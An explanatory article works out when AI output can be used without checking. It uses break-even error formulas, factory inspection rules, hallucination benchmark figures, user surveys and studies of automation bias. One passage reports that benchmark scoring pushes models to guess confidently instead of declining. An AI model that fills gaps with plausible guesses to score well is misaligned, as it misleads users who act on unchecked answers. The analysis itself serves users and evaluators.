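# What error rate would justify relying on AI output without checking it

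## The error rate at which checking stops paying

Whether it is reasonable to rely on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system without checking it depends on how often the system errs, how much harm an error does, how much work a check takes, and how many errors a check would catch. Factory engineers faced the same problem with machine parts decades before language models existed, and their calculations apply to AI output with small changes.

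*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) examines what it means for AI to save time, using the example of an analyst who has to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. Writing the brief by hand takes ninety minutes. If an AI model drafts it and the analyst checks the draft against the filings, finding and correcting two wrong figures, the work takes thirty-four minutes. A less careful colleague reads the same draft, likes it and sends it off after six minutes. The colleague saves another twenty-eight minutes but passes on two wrong figures, and we can't judge whether the time saved justified the errors without knowing what the figures were for.

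The colleague's action was *unverified reliance*, which means acting on an output that no person, source or program has individually checked. The relevant error rate is the *residual error rate*, the share of outputs still wrong when someone acts on them, after any automatic checks. The benefit of further checking is limited by the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a checker, human or automatic, notices. For people, this is usually well below 100%. The *human baseline* is the error rate of the people or existing process that the machine would replace. In this case, it is how often an analyst working alone would get a figure wrong.

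Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, sorts uses of AI by the cost of an error and the cost of validating the output. Pictures are low on both, since a bad one does little harm and a glance is enough to judge it. Code could fall anywhere. An experienced programmer can probably find the faults in a routine they could have written themselves, while a non-programmer who generates code for a safety-critical system risks grave errors and has no easy way to find them. A formula can quantify these differences.

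### The break-even formula

Let *p* be the residual error rate, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, *c* the cost of checking one output, *d* the detection rate, and *r* the cost of fixing a caught error. Assume the checker never mistakes a correct output for a wrong one.

Someone who uses every output unchecked loses, on average per output,

*pL*.

Someone who checks every output pays *c* each time. In a share *pd* of cases the output is wrong and the checker notices, which costs *r* to put right. In a share *p*(1 − *d*) the output is wrong and the checker misses it, which costs *L* as before. The average is

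*c* + *pdr* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

Checking pays when this sum is smaller than *pL*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves *c* + *pdr* < *pdL*, and so, provided that *L* is greater than *r*, checking pays when

*p* > *c* / (*d*(*L* − *r*)).

The right-hand side is the *break-even error rate*, at which checking every output costs as much as it saves. Suppose a check costs $5, the checker notices 80% of errors, and fixing an error costs nothing once someone has found it. Then the break-even rate depends on the loss alone:

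| Loss from an uncaught error | Break-even error rate | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 12.5% | 1 output in 8 |
| $500 | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| $50,000 | 0.0125% | 1 in 8,000 |

An AI system with a 1% error rate is easily accurate enough to use unchecked for the $50 task and just accurate enough for the $500 task. For the $50,000 task, its error rate is eighty times too high. There is therefore no general figure for "accurate enough".

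If fixing a caught error costs $20, the break-even rate for the $50 task rises from 12.5% to about 21%, because catching the error now saves less. If the checker notices only 40% of errors, every break-even rate in the table doubles, because checking prevents fewer losses. The output is no safer than it was, though. At a 1% error rate and a $50,000 loss per error, unchecked use still costs $500 per output on average.

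The formula also assumes that every check is equally thorough, but people choose how carefully to read. Lijo models the check as a search in which each further minute has a smaller chance of turning up the error. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it causes 600 minutes of trouble, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who judges the risk correctly checks just long enough that 0.85% of finished work is still wrong, whether the AI errs 5% or 20% of the time. In this model, a more accurate AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce errors in the finished product until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors easier to find does reduce them, and halving the average search time would halve the number that escape. The escape rate is exactly constant only for the kind of search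 Lijo assumes, and it drifted in simulations of other kinds.

### The comparison with doing the work without AI

An error rate below break-even makes unchecked use cheaper than checked use. It could still be a worse choice than leaving the AI out. Write *H* for the cost of doing the task without AI, *A* for the cost of getting the AI's output and *h* for the human baseline. Doing the task without AI costs *H* + *hL* on average and unverified reliance costs *A* + *pL*, so reliance wins when

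*p* < *h* + (*H* − *A*)/*L*.

The AI can err more often than a person, as long as the saving in labour covers the cost of the extra errors. Suppose a task costs $60 by hand, people get it wrong 2% of the time, and the AI costs almost nothing. If an error costs $500, the AI can be wrong up to 14% of the time before a person working alone becomes the better choice. If an error costs $50,000, the limit is 2.12%. As errors become more expensive, the saving in labour matters less, and the limit approaches the person's own error rate.

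Relying on unchecked AI output is justified only if it costs less than both having a person do the task alone and checking the AI's output. If an error causes a $50,000 loss, an AI with a 1% error rate costs an average of $500 per task when nobody checks it, compared with $1,060 for a person working alone. Adding the $5 check from the table, which detects 80% of errors, lowers the AI's average cost to $105. Checking is therefore still worthwhile, even though the AI makes half as many errors as the person. Developers most often offer evidence that an AI system beats the human baseline, but that evidence is not enough to decide whether to check its output.

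When nobody knows how large the loss from an error is, Lijo calculates how large it can be before the AI stops being worth using. Lijo divides the time the AI saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI was worth using only if a client could discover and undo a wrong answer for less than the equivalent of about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

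Checking can also take so long that it uses up all the time AI saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of AI models with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the professionals did. But if an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is not better than a professional's, the speedup shrinks to 1.12 times. For the weaker GPT-4o, the figure is 0.87, so the experts would have finished sooner by doing every task themselves.

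Those models are now well out of date, and a better model would need fewer redos, but its output would still need review. Lijo calculates that even a perfect model that answered instantly would make this workflow at most about 3.7 times faster, because reviewing the output would still take 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for an expert to do the work unaided. Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the time that people spend reviewing one another's work, so the comparison somewhat favors the unaided expert. As models improve, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the temptation to drop it grows.

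### Deming's rule for factory parts

The break-even rule comes from manufacturing. The statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out in his book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory buys parts, a few of them defective, and can test each one on arrival or send them all to the assembly line untested. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) states the rule in terms of *k*₁, the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂, the cost of taking apart and repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the average share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below. This is the formula given above, with a detection rate of 100% and *k*₂ in place of *L* − *r*.

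Deming's own example was a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so the company lost almost the full price of each test, which came to $17.76 per television with 60 circuits in a set. The same book describes a department store where checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, which gives a break-even rate of 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store did best to check them all.

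If every part is equally likely to be bad, the rule recommends inspecting either all of them or none, because the expected gain from inspecting is the same for each part. Lijo found similar behavior in a Claude model that checked briefs drafted by another AI. Its instructions set a price for each look at the source documents and for each error that got through. When told the true error rate, the model checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, and it switched from nothing to everything between error rates of 2% and 5%. The prices in its instructions implied a break-even rate of 4.5%.

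Deming's version assumes a perfect inspector, although his paper *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) had examined how sensitive inspection results are to the person inspecting. The assumption matters little, because an inspector who misses a steady share of defects changes the threshold, as *d* does in the formula, but does not change the all-or-none form.

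Deming's other main assumption, that the process is stable, is harder to drop. The defect rate may vary by chance around a constant average, but it must not drift or jump. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology at a manufacturer, called it critical to monitor the process continuously with control charts, which plot the defect rate over time and show when it leaves its usual range. He thought it equally critical that no batch from a bad spell reach the inspection point. Deming's "no inspection" therefore still includes enough inspection to know that the process hasn't changed. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part, but in several of the factory cases Papadakis analysed, full inspection continued indefinitely. With an AI system, the error rate can shift overnight when the model is updated or when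 users start asking it different things.

In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a delivery and uses the result to accept or reject the whole delivery. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, traces its early use to the American military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. The military could not test every bullet because testing used them up, but testing none risked disaster in battle. Deming considered acceptance sampling a waste of money because, in a perfectly stable process, defects fall at random and a sample gives no information about the parts outside it. Statisticians who defended sampling replied that this argument assumes what the buyer is trying to find out. A buyer who does not know the defect rate, or who suspects that some batches are much worse than others, does learn about the rest from a sample.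 That buyer may do better by testing a few parts and using the result to decide what to do with the rest than by testing all or none.

The defenders' case seems stronger for AI, since few users know their system's error rate on their own tasks. But sampling has limits. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier with three bad parts in its last million. The next delivery of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 of the parts and finding them all good raises that to 99.7%, and it takes 760 to reach 99.9%. That improvement is hardly worth the labour, but inspection has some use in detecting changes in the supplier's process. With a record like that, Baudin would treat a single bad part as evidence of such a change and inspect everything until the supplier had dealt with the cause. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026)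 describes a similar limit for AI-written text. Spot checks are least informative when a text is largely correct with a few hidden errors, and they become less informative as the text gets longer.

### Why one average error rate is not enough

Baudin's main complaint about Deming's formula is that managers cannot easily work out the cost of letting a defect through. Most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, and it grows the further the defect travels before someone finds it. The cost is even harder to work out for AI output, because one system can make errors of very different kinds. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to grade GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to a professional. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis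 or advice to commit fraud.

A small share of grave errors can determine whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, with errors that cost $50 in 4.9% of cases and $50,000 in 0.1%. A check costs $5 and catches 80% of both kinds. Someone who puts the typical $50 loss into the formula gets a break-even rate of 12.5% and stops checking. But the average loss per output is $2.45 from the ordinary errors and $50 from the grave ones, so the check prevents about $42 in losses per output. *L* should be the average loss over all errors, which may depend mostly on errors too rare for a user to have seen.

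The error rate and the cost per error also have to use the same definition of an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the record. The share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A threshold calculated from an error rate under one standard and a cost per error under another is meaningless.

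Outputs also differ in how likely they are to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work that financial firms do every day. None of the models made errors when copying fixed fields out of fund documents, but together they were wrong about 20% of the time when working out whether a closing balance followed from an opening balance and a list of transactions. One model was wrong 7.3% of the time across all the tasks but 68% of the time on the balances. For a firm whose break-even rate was 12.5%, the average would have justified using that model unchecked, even on the balances. A firm can avoid this mistake by applying the formula to each kind of task separately or, where a system's stated confidence helps predict its errors, by checking only the doubtful outputs.

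This all assumes that the user roughly knows the error rate. In another part of Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer's instructions said that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, none did. Overestimating the error rate does less harm. In Lijo's model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the consequences of missed errors. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven.

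## Factual answers from chatbots: measured error rates and what users check

When someone asks a chatbot a factual question, *p* in the break-even formula is the chance that the answer it gives is wrong. Published scores seldom measure that chance. Most measure *hallucination*, which happens when a language model presents a false statement as fact, but testers divide the number of false statements by different totals: all the questions asked, only those the model answered, only those it failed to get right, or the separate claims in a long text. A user who puts the wrong rate into the formula can misestimate *p* by a factor of two or more.

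### What the AA-Omniscience test counts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argued in *AA-Omniscience* that a test should measure *abstention*, or declining to answer when in doubt, as well as correctness. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, therefore penalises wrong answers but not refusals. According to the company's results page for the first version, an AI system wrote the 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

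In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions. Version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, drops those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models and those from the old public set. It also adds new questions and corrects some that were ambiguous or mistaken. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools such as web search.

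Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Only Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%.

These percentages don't mean that half of what Claude Opus 5.5 tells people is false. The results page for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

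incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't get right. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, answers nine wrongly and declines one, its hallucination rate is 90%, though only 9% of its answers are wrong. People misread this rate often enough that in December 2025 VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained why a reported rate of 91% didn't make that model inaccurate.

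A low rate can also mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in 2026 for the first version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that was far from the top for accuracy.

### From a published score to the chance of a wrong answer

Calculating the number a user needs requires both the hallucination rate and the accuracy figure. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon might be asked 100 questions from the test.

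1. It answers 58 correctly, which leaves 42.
2. It gives a wrong answer to 11% of those 42, or about 4.6 questions.
3. It declines the other 37.4 or answers them only in part.
4. Leaving the partial answers aside, the user receives 58 + 4.6 = 62.6 answers, of which 4.6 are wrong.

The chance that an answer is wrong is therefore 4.6/62.6, or 7.4%, which is about one in fourteen. With *a* for accuracy and *g* for the hallucination rate, the general formula is

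*g*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *g*(1 − *a*)).

The published figures group partial answers with refusals. A user would see a partial answer like any other, so the share of answers that are not fully right is somewhat higher than 7.4%.

The same calculation works for other models on version 1.1. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score are enough to calculate the third. In the table, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, were calculated this way. All the inputs are rounded, so the last column may be off by about a point.

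| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model that Artificial Analysis listed, but nearly a quarter of its answers were wrong. It answered more questions correctly than the Gemini models and also guessed far more. The last column is the relevant one for someone who won't check a chatbot's answers. Someone who will check every answer may do better with the model that has the most right answers.

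With 3,000 questions, chance moves Carbon's share of wrong answers by less than one percentage point, but changing the question set can move a model's share much more. On September 30, 2026, when the first version of the question set was still in use, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon. By the formula above, 13% of its answers were wrong. Four weeks later, on version 1.1 of the question set, that share was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%. A user with a break-even error rate of 10% would have checked Argon's answers based on the September figures but not based on the October ones.

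Error rates in ordinary conversation are probably lower than those in the table. The test excludes questions that most models got right, while people ask chatbots many easy things. The models also had to answer from memory, though many chatbots can look things up. How much lower the rate is depends on what a person asks, and someone with unusual questions, such as ones about local tax rules, may see a rate closer to the benchmark's than to that of the average chat.

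Web search also introduces errors, because a model can misreport what it finds. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on news and found that they misrepresented it in 45% of the cases evaluated, according to the data site Voronoi. That figure is a year old, and it can't be used directly in the formula because an answer can misrepresent a news story and still get the fact the user wanted right. But error rates can rise this high when testers judge whole answers about recent events instead of checking for one correct name or date.

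### Errors per claim and errors per response

Because many chatbot answers contain far more than one fact, testers often split them into separate claims and check each one. OpenAI tested its 2025 GPT-5 models and some predecessors this way, with web browsing switched off. Average hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7% across seven models and three sets of prompts. These results are now historical, but testers still count errors this way, and a rate of 1% per claim understates the chance that an answer with many claims contains at least one error.

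If a response makes 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of responses contain at least one error. If errors cluster, as they would when a model confuses two people with the same name and gets the whole biography wrong, fewer responses contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. Without knowing how the errors are distributed, we can say only that between 1% and 20% of responses contain an error.

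Whether a user needs the error rate per claim or per response depends on how they use the response. A reader who takes a single date from a long biography needs the rate per claim. Someone who follows a ten-step travel plan, where one wrong connection spoils the trip, needs the rate per response. In that case, *L* is the average harm from a response with at least one error.

### When a chatbot should decline to answer

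A chatbot can lower its share of wrong answers by getting more questions right or by declining more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks discourage declining. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests end up with models that guess.

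Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of the question, how confident it has to be. With a threshold *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a chance *q* of being right can expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. At 75% it costs three points, at 90% nine and at 99% ninety-nine.

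The net score on AA-Omniscience adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Rescoring the same answers with a heavier penalty for wrong ones changes the models' ranking.

| Model | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 42 | 29 |
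| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Carbon leads at the two lower thresholds. At 90%, Argon leads because it declines more often, and the Claude models would have scored higher by declining every question. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Claude models, because they might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the heavier penalty. But the scores in the last column still apply to a user who gets the same answers and loses nine times as much from a wrong one as they gain from a right one.

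The right threshold, *t*, is one minus the user's break-even error rate. If a check costs $5 and always finds the correct answer, and acting on a wrong answer costs $50, the break-even rate is 10%, so the user should accept an answer unchecked only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. With the imperfect checker from the previous section, who catches 80% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 12.5%, so *t* is 87.5% and the penalty is seven points. If the loss is $50,000 instead, *t* is 99.9875% and the penalty is 7,999 points.

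A novelist and a patient might ask a general chatbot the same question about a drug, and its developer can't know which of them is asking, so no fixed confidence threshold for answering can suit both. Kalai and colleagues deal with this by stating the threshold in the instructions. A chatbot could also show its confidence next to each answer and let users apply their own threshold. That would often be better than a refusal, since a doubtful answer can still give someone a place to start checking.

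The threshold applies to each answer separately, and some of Carbon's answers are much more likely to be wrong than its average error rate of 7.4% suggests. Carbon gave about 12.5 more answers per hundred questions than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong ones, a net error rate of one in five for the additional answers. A user with a break-even error rate of 12.5% should therefore check those answers. The two models differ in which questions they can answer correctly, so the comparison is only a rough guide to which of Carbon's answers are unreliable.

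All of this assumes good *calibration*, or agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Suppose instead that it is overconfident, and those answers are right only 70% of the time. In the example with the $5 check and the $50 loss, using such an answer unchecked costs $15 on average, three times the price of the check. Under the 90% threshold, the model scores an average of minus two points per answer, compared with zero for declining.

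Underconfidence costs less in this example. If the model estimates an 85% chance of being right when the true chance is 95%, it declines the question and the user spends $5 finding the answer. Relying on the model's answer would have lost $2.50 on average, so the unnecessary refusal wastes $2.50, compared with $10 for the overconfident answer. The gap widens as the loss from an error grows, because an unnecessary refusal can never waste more than the price of the check.

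A well-calibrated model can still have a high hallucination rate. If a perfectly calibrated model answers whenever its confidence is above 50%, it will be wrong on four in ten of the questions where its confidence is 60%. That threshold suits the scoring but may suit few users. To measure calibration, testers have to compare the model's stated confidence with its results, and the hallucination rate doesn't include stated confidence.

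### What users say they check

Chatbots rarely give a reliable confidence figure, so people decide for themselves what to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their use of ChatGPT. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and consisted mostly of open questions. Of the 187 respondents who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

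A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check based on the consequences of a mistake. They checked material for university essays or work, but not general knowledge or trivia. One participant said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they knew less about the subject, or when the answer seemed illogical. This is close to the break-even formula because it considers both the loss and the error rate. The participant's own knowledge matters because someone who knows the subject can often check an answer just by reading it.

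Another participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be acceptable and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This works as a guide to behaviour, but it confuses the chatbot's accuracy with the accuracy the user needs. A more important question raises the accuracy needed without making the chatbot less accurate. Someone who confuses the two may keep believing that casual answers are nearly always right, and apply that belief to a question whose stakes they haven't noticed.

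Other participants checked only when an answer looked strange. This catches some errors with little effort, but hallucinations tend to be fluent and plausible, so a user who relies on it will accept most of the convincing ones. Of the participants who knew they had encountered hallucinations, 58% had recognised them mainly by poor content, but their reports exclude any hallucinations they didn't recognise. Among all users, 14% were unsure whether they had encountered any.

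The 38% figure is probably too high an estimate of how many people really check everything. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and 82% of the users already knew about hallucinations. The survey also showed participants an example of a hallucination, which alarmed some of them enough to change their opinion of ChatGPT on the spot. Some people reported always verifying what ChatGPT told them but also admitted accepting its summaries without question. Perhaps they thought of a summary as a service and not as information, though summaries can also contain false statements.

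Other surveys give quite different figures. Ryser and colleagues cite a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because half of the German-speaking users checked sometimes, and someone who checks sometimes could truthfully report both verifying AI answers and having relied on one without verifying it.

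People who have more trouble with AI answers report more checking. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had received answers that were unreliable, poorly supported or irrelevant to where they lived, 91.5% reported verifying outputs, compared with 80.8% of the rest. Respondents who reported more kinds of difficulty with AI also consulted more sources when they checked, but the correlation was weak (0.147). These results fit the break-even rule, but checking could also be the cause, because people who check more will find more errors. The 91.5% includes anyone who verifies at all, so it doesn't show what share of answers they use without checking.

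All these figures are self-reports, mostly about models that are now well out of date. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. Logs would help show whether people ask a chatbot for its sources or challenge its answers, but not whether they check a book, another website or a colleague. A better study would record participants' whole screens, with their consent, and then test whether the answers they used were right.

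### Three everyday questions

The break-even formula can show which of these habits make sense. Take three questions: what year a film came out, asked out of curiosity; whether yogurt can replace buttermilk in a cake; and whether a prescribed medicine is safe to take with a common painkiller. Suppose the user values their time at $30 an hour. The losses below are assumed averages over all wrong answers, including harmless ones.

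| Question | Check | Cost of check | Errors the check catches | Loss from an error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film's year | 1 minute online | $0.50 | 95% | $1 | 53% |
| Cake ingredient | 2 minutes with a recipe book | $1 | 90% | $10 | 11% |
| Two medicines | 10-minute call to a pharmacist | $5 | 95% | $20,000 | 0.026% |

The film question needs no check with any of the four models, even at the error rates they had on a hard benchmark. For the cake question, if the benchmark's rates applied, answers from Argon or Carbon would be good enough to use unchecked, but those from Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 would not. Cooking questions are probably easier than the benchmark's, so all four models may be good enough.

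The answer to the medicine question needs checking with every model in the table. The $20,000 average loss is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the loss were only $200, the break-even error rate would be 2.6%, still below Argon's 4%. With a $20,000 loss, a chatbot would have to be wrong less than once in 3,800 answers. Even a perfect score on a test the size of AA-Omniscience couldn't establish that. A model that made no errors in 3,000 questions could still have a true error rate of up to one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was low enough, a model would have to answer about 11,400 suitable medical questions without an error.

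The same assumptions can be used to estimate the cost of each habit in the surveys. A person might ask 100 questions: 70 like the film question, 29 like the cake question and one about medicines. If 7.4% of the answers in each group are wrong, checking nothing costs about $1,500 on average, nearly all of it from the medical question. Checking everything costs about $145, including the time spent and the errors that checking misses. Checking only the medical answer costs about $106.

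By this estimate, the 38% who report checking everything are being a little wasteful, and the 11% who never check are taking a much larger risk. For the majority who check selectively, the cost depends on how they choose what to check. Choosing by the stakes costs the least. If they check only answers that look odd, and a quarter of wrong answers do, their average cost is still more than $1,100, because the wrong answer about medicines will usually look fine.

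## Experiments on how well people catch a machine's mistakes

The examples so far have usually assumed a detection rate, *d*, of 80% or more. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, measured something close to this rate long before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, they give people an aid, such as an alarm or an automatic diagnosis, that errs at a known rate, and record what people do when it is wrong.

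### The reliability crossover

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, and fitted a straight line relating the scores to how often the aid was right. The line crossed zero, meaning no net benefit or harm, where the aid was right 70% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). People tended to do better with an aid than without one only when it was right more often than that.

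Five years later Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) redid the analysis in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They wanted to know whether a program's predictions of conflicts between aircraft were accurate enough to show on air traffic controllers' radar screens. Wickens and Dixon's abstract mentions 20 studies, but Rein and colleagues counted 16. They kept nine of these and added three others. Most of the studies they dropped did not compare a specific aid with unaided work. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is regardless of how many people took part.

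With 12 studies and 34 comparisons, the crossover was estimated at 65%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. Even that interval may understate the uncertainty, because only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and both came from one research group that used similar flying tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate. Whether the FAA's program passed depended on which of its successes Rein and colleagues counted. Its reliability was above the interval when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below it when they left those out.

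The crossover applies to people who are still doing the job themselves. Wickens and Dixon included a study only if users could see all the raw data that the aid used and knew that the aid could be wrong. For them, a warning that is right 70% of the time can be a useful hint. That doesn't justify relying on the aid without checking, because someone who acted on it alone would be wrong 30% of the time, which is 24 times the break-even error rate of 1.25% for a $5 check and a $500 loss.

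An aid can harm people even when they can see the data and are free to ignore the aid. Wickens and Colcombe give the likely reason in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. People depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but they may keep depending on it below about 75% reliability, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Automation bias and the response to accuracy

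*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong. In experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Whenever something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and participants could check the diagnosis on other displays. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, depending on the experiment.

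Most people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the information they needed to verify it. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were especially likely to skip these checks. A minority opened all the right displays and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Based on their experiments, Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of these people notice the contradiction and discount it, while others look at the data without taking it in.

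The detection rate is the probability that the checker looks at the relevant evidence multiplied by the probability that a checker who looks recognises the error. Someone who opens the source for 60% of outputs and spots 90% of the errors when they do has a detection rate of 54%. Teaching that person to read more carefully could raise it to 60% at most.

People agree with a machine only slightly less often when they know it is unreliable. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had lay participants use a model's predictions to help them predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In one experiment, all participants saw a model that was right 80% of the time, but they were told different accuracies. Their *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the final answer matched the model's,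 was about 75% when they were told the model was 60% accurate and about 82% when they were told it was 95% accurate. Both agreement rates are Tajima's (2026) readings of the published graphs, reported in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. In a later experiment by Lu and Yin, the model's actual accuracy varied, and agreement was 64% with a 50% accurate model and 66% with an 80% accurate one.

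A model's accuracy and the rate at which people agreed with it together give the minimum share of cases people misjudged, though not the exact share. If a model really were 60% accurate, 40% of its predictions would be wrong, so people who rejected only 25% of them would trust it too much and accept wrong predictions in at least 15% of all cases. If the model were 95% accurate and they rejected 18%, they would trust it too little and reject correct predictions in at least 13% of all cases.

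### Rare errors are easier to miss

The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a machine becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and step in. The best measurements of something similar come from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

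People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They note that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. People demand more evidence before they report a rare target, and they may also stop searching sooner, but they can still tell a target from its surroundings. Attention also matters, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, an experiment with 60 people.

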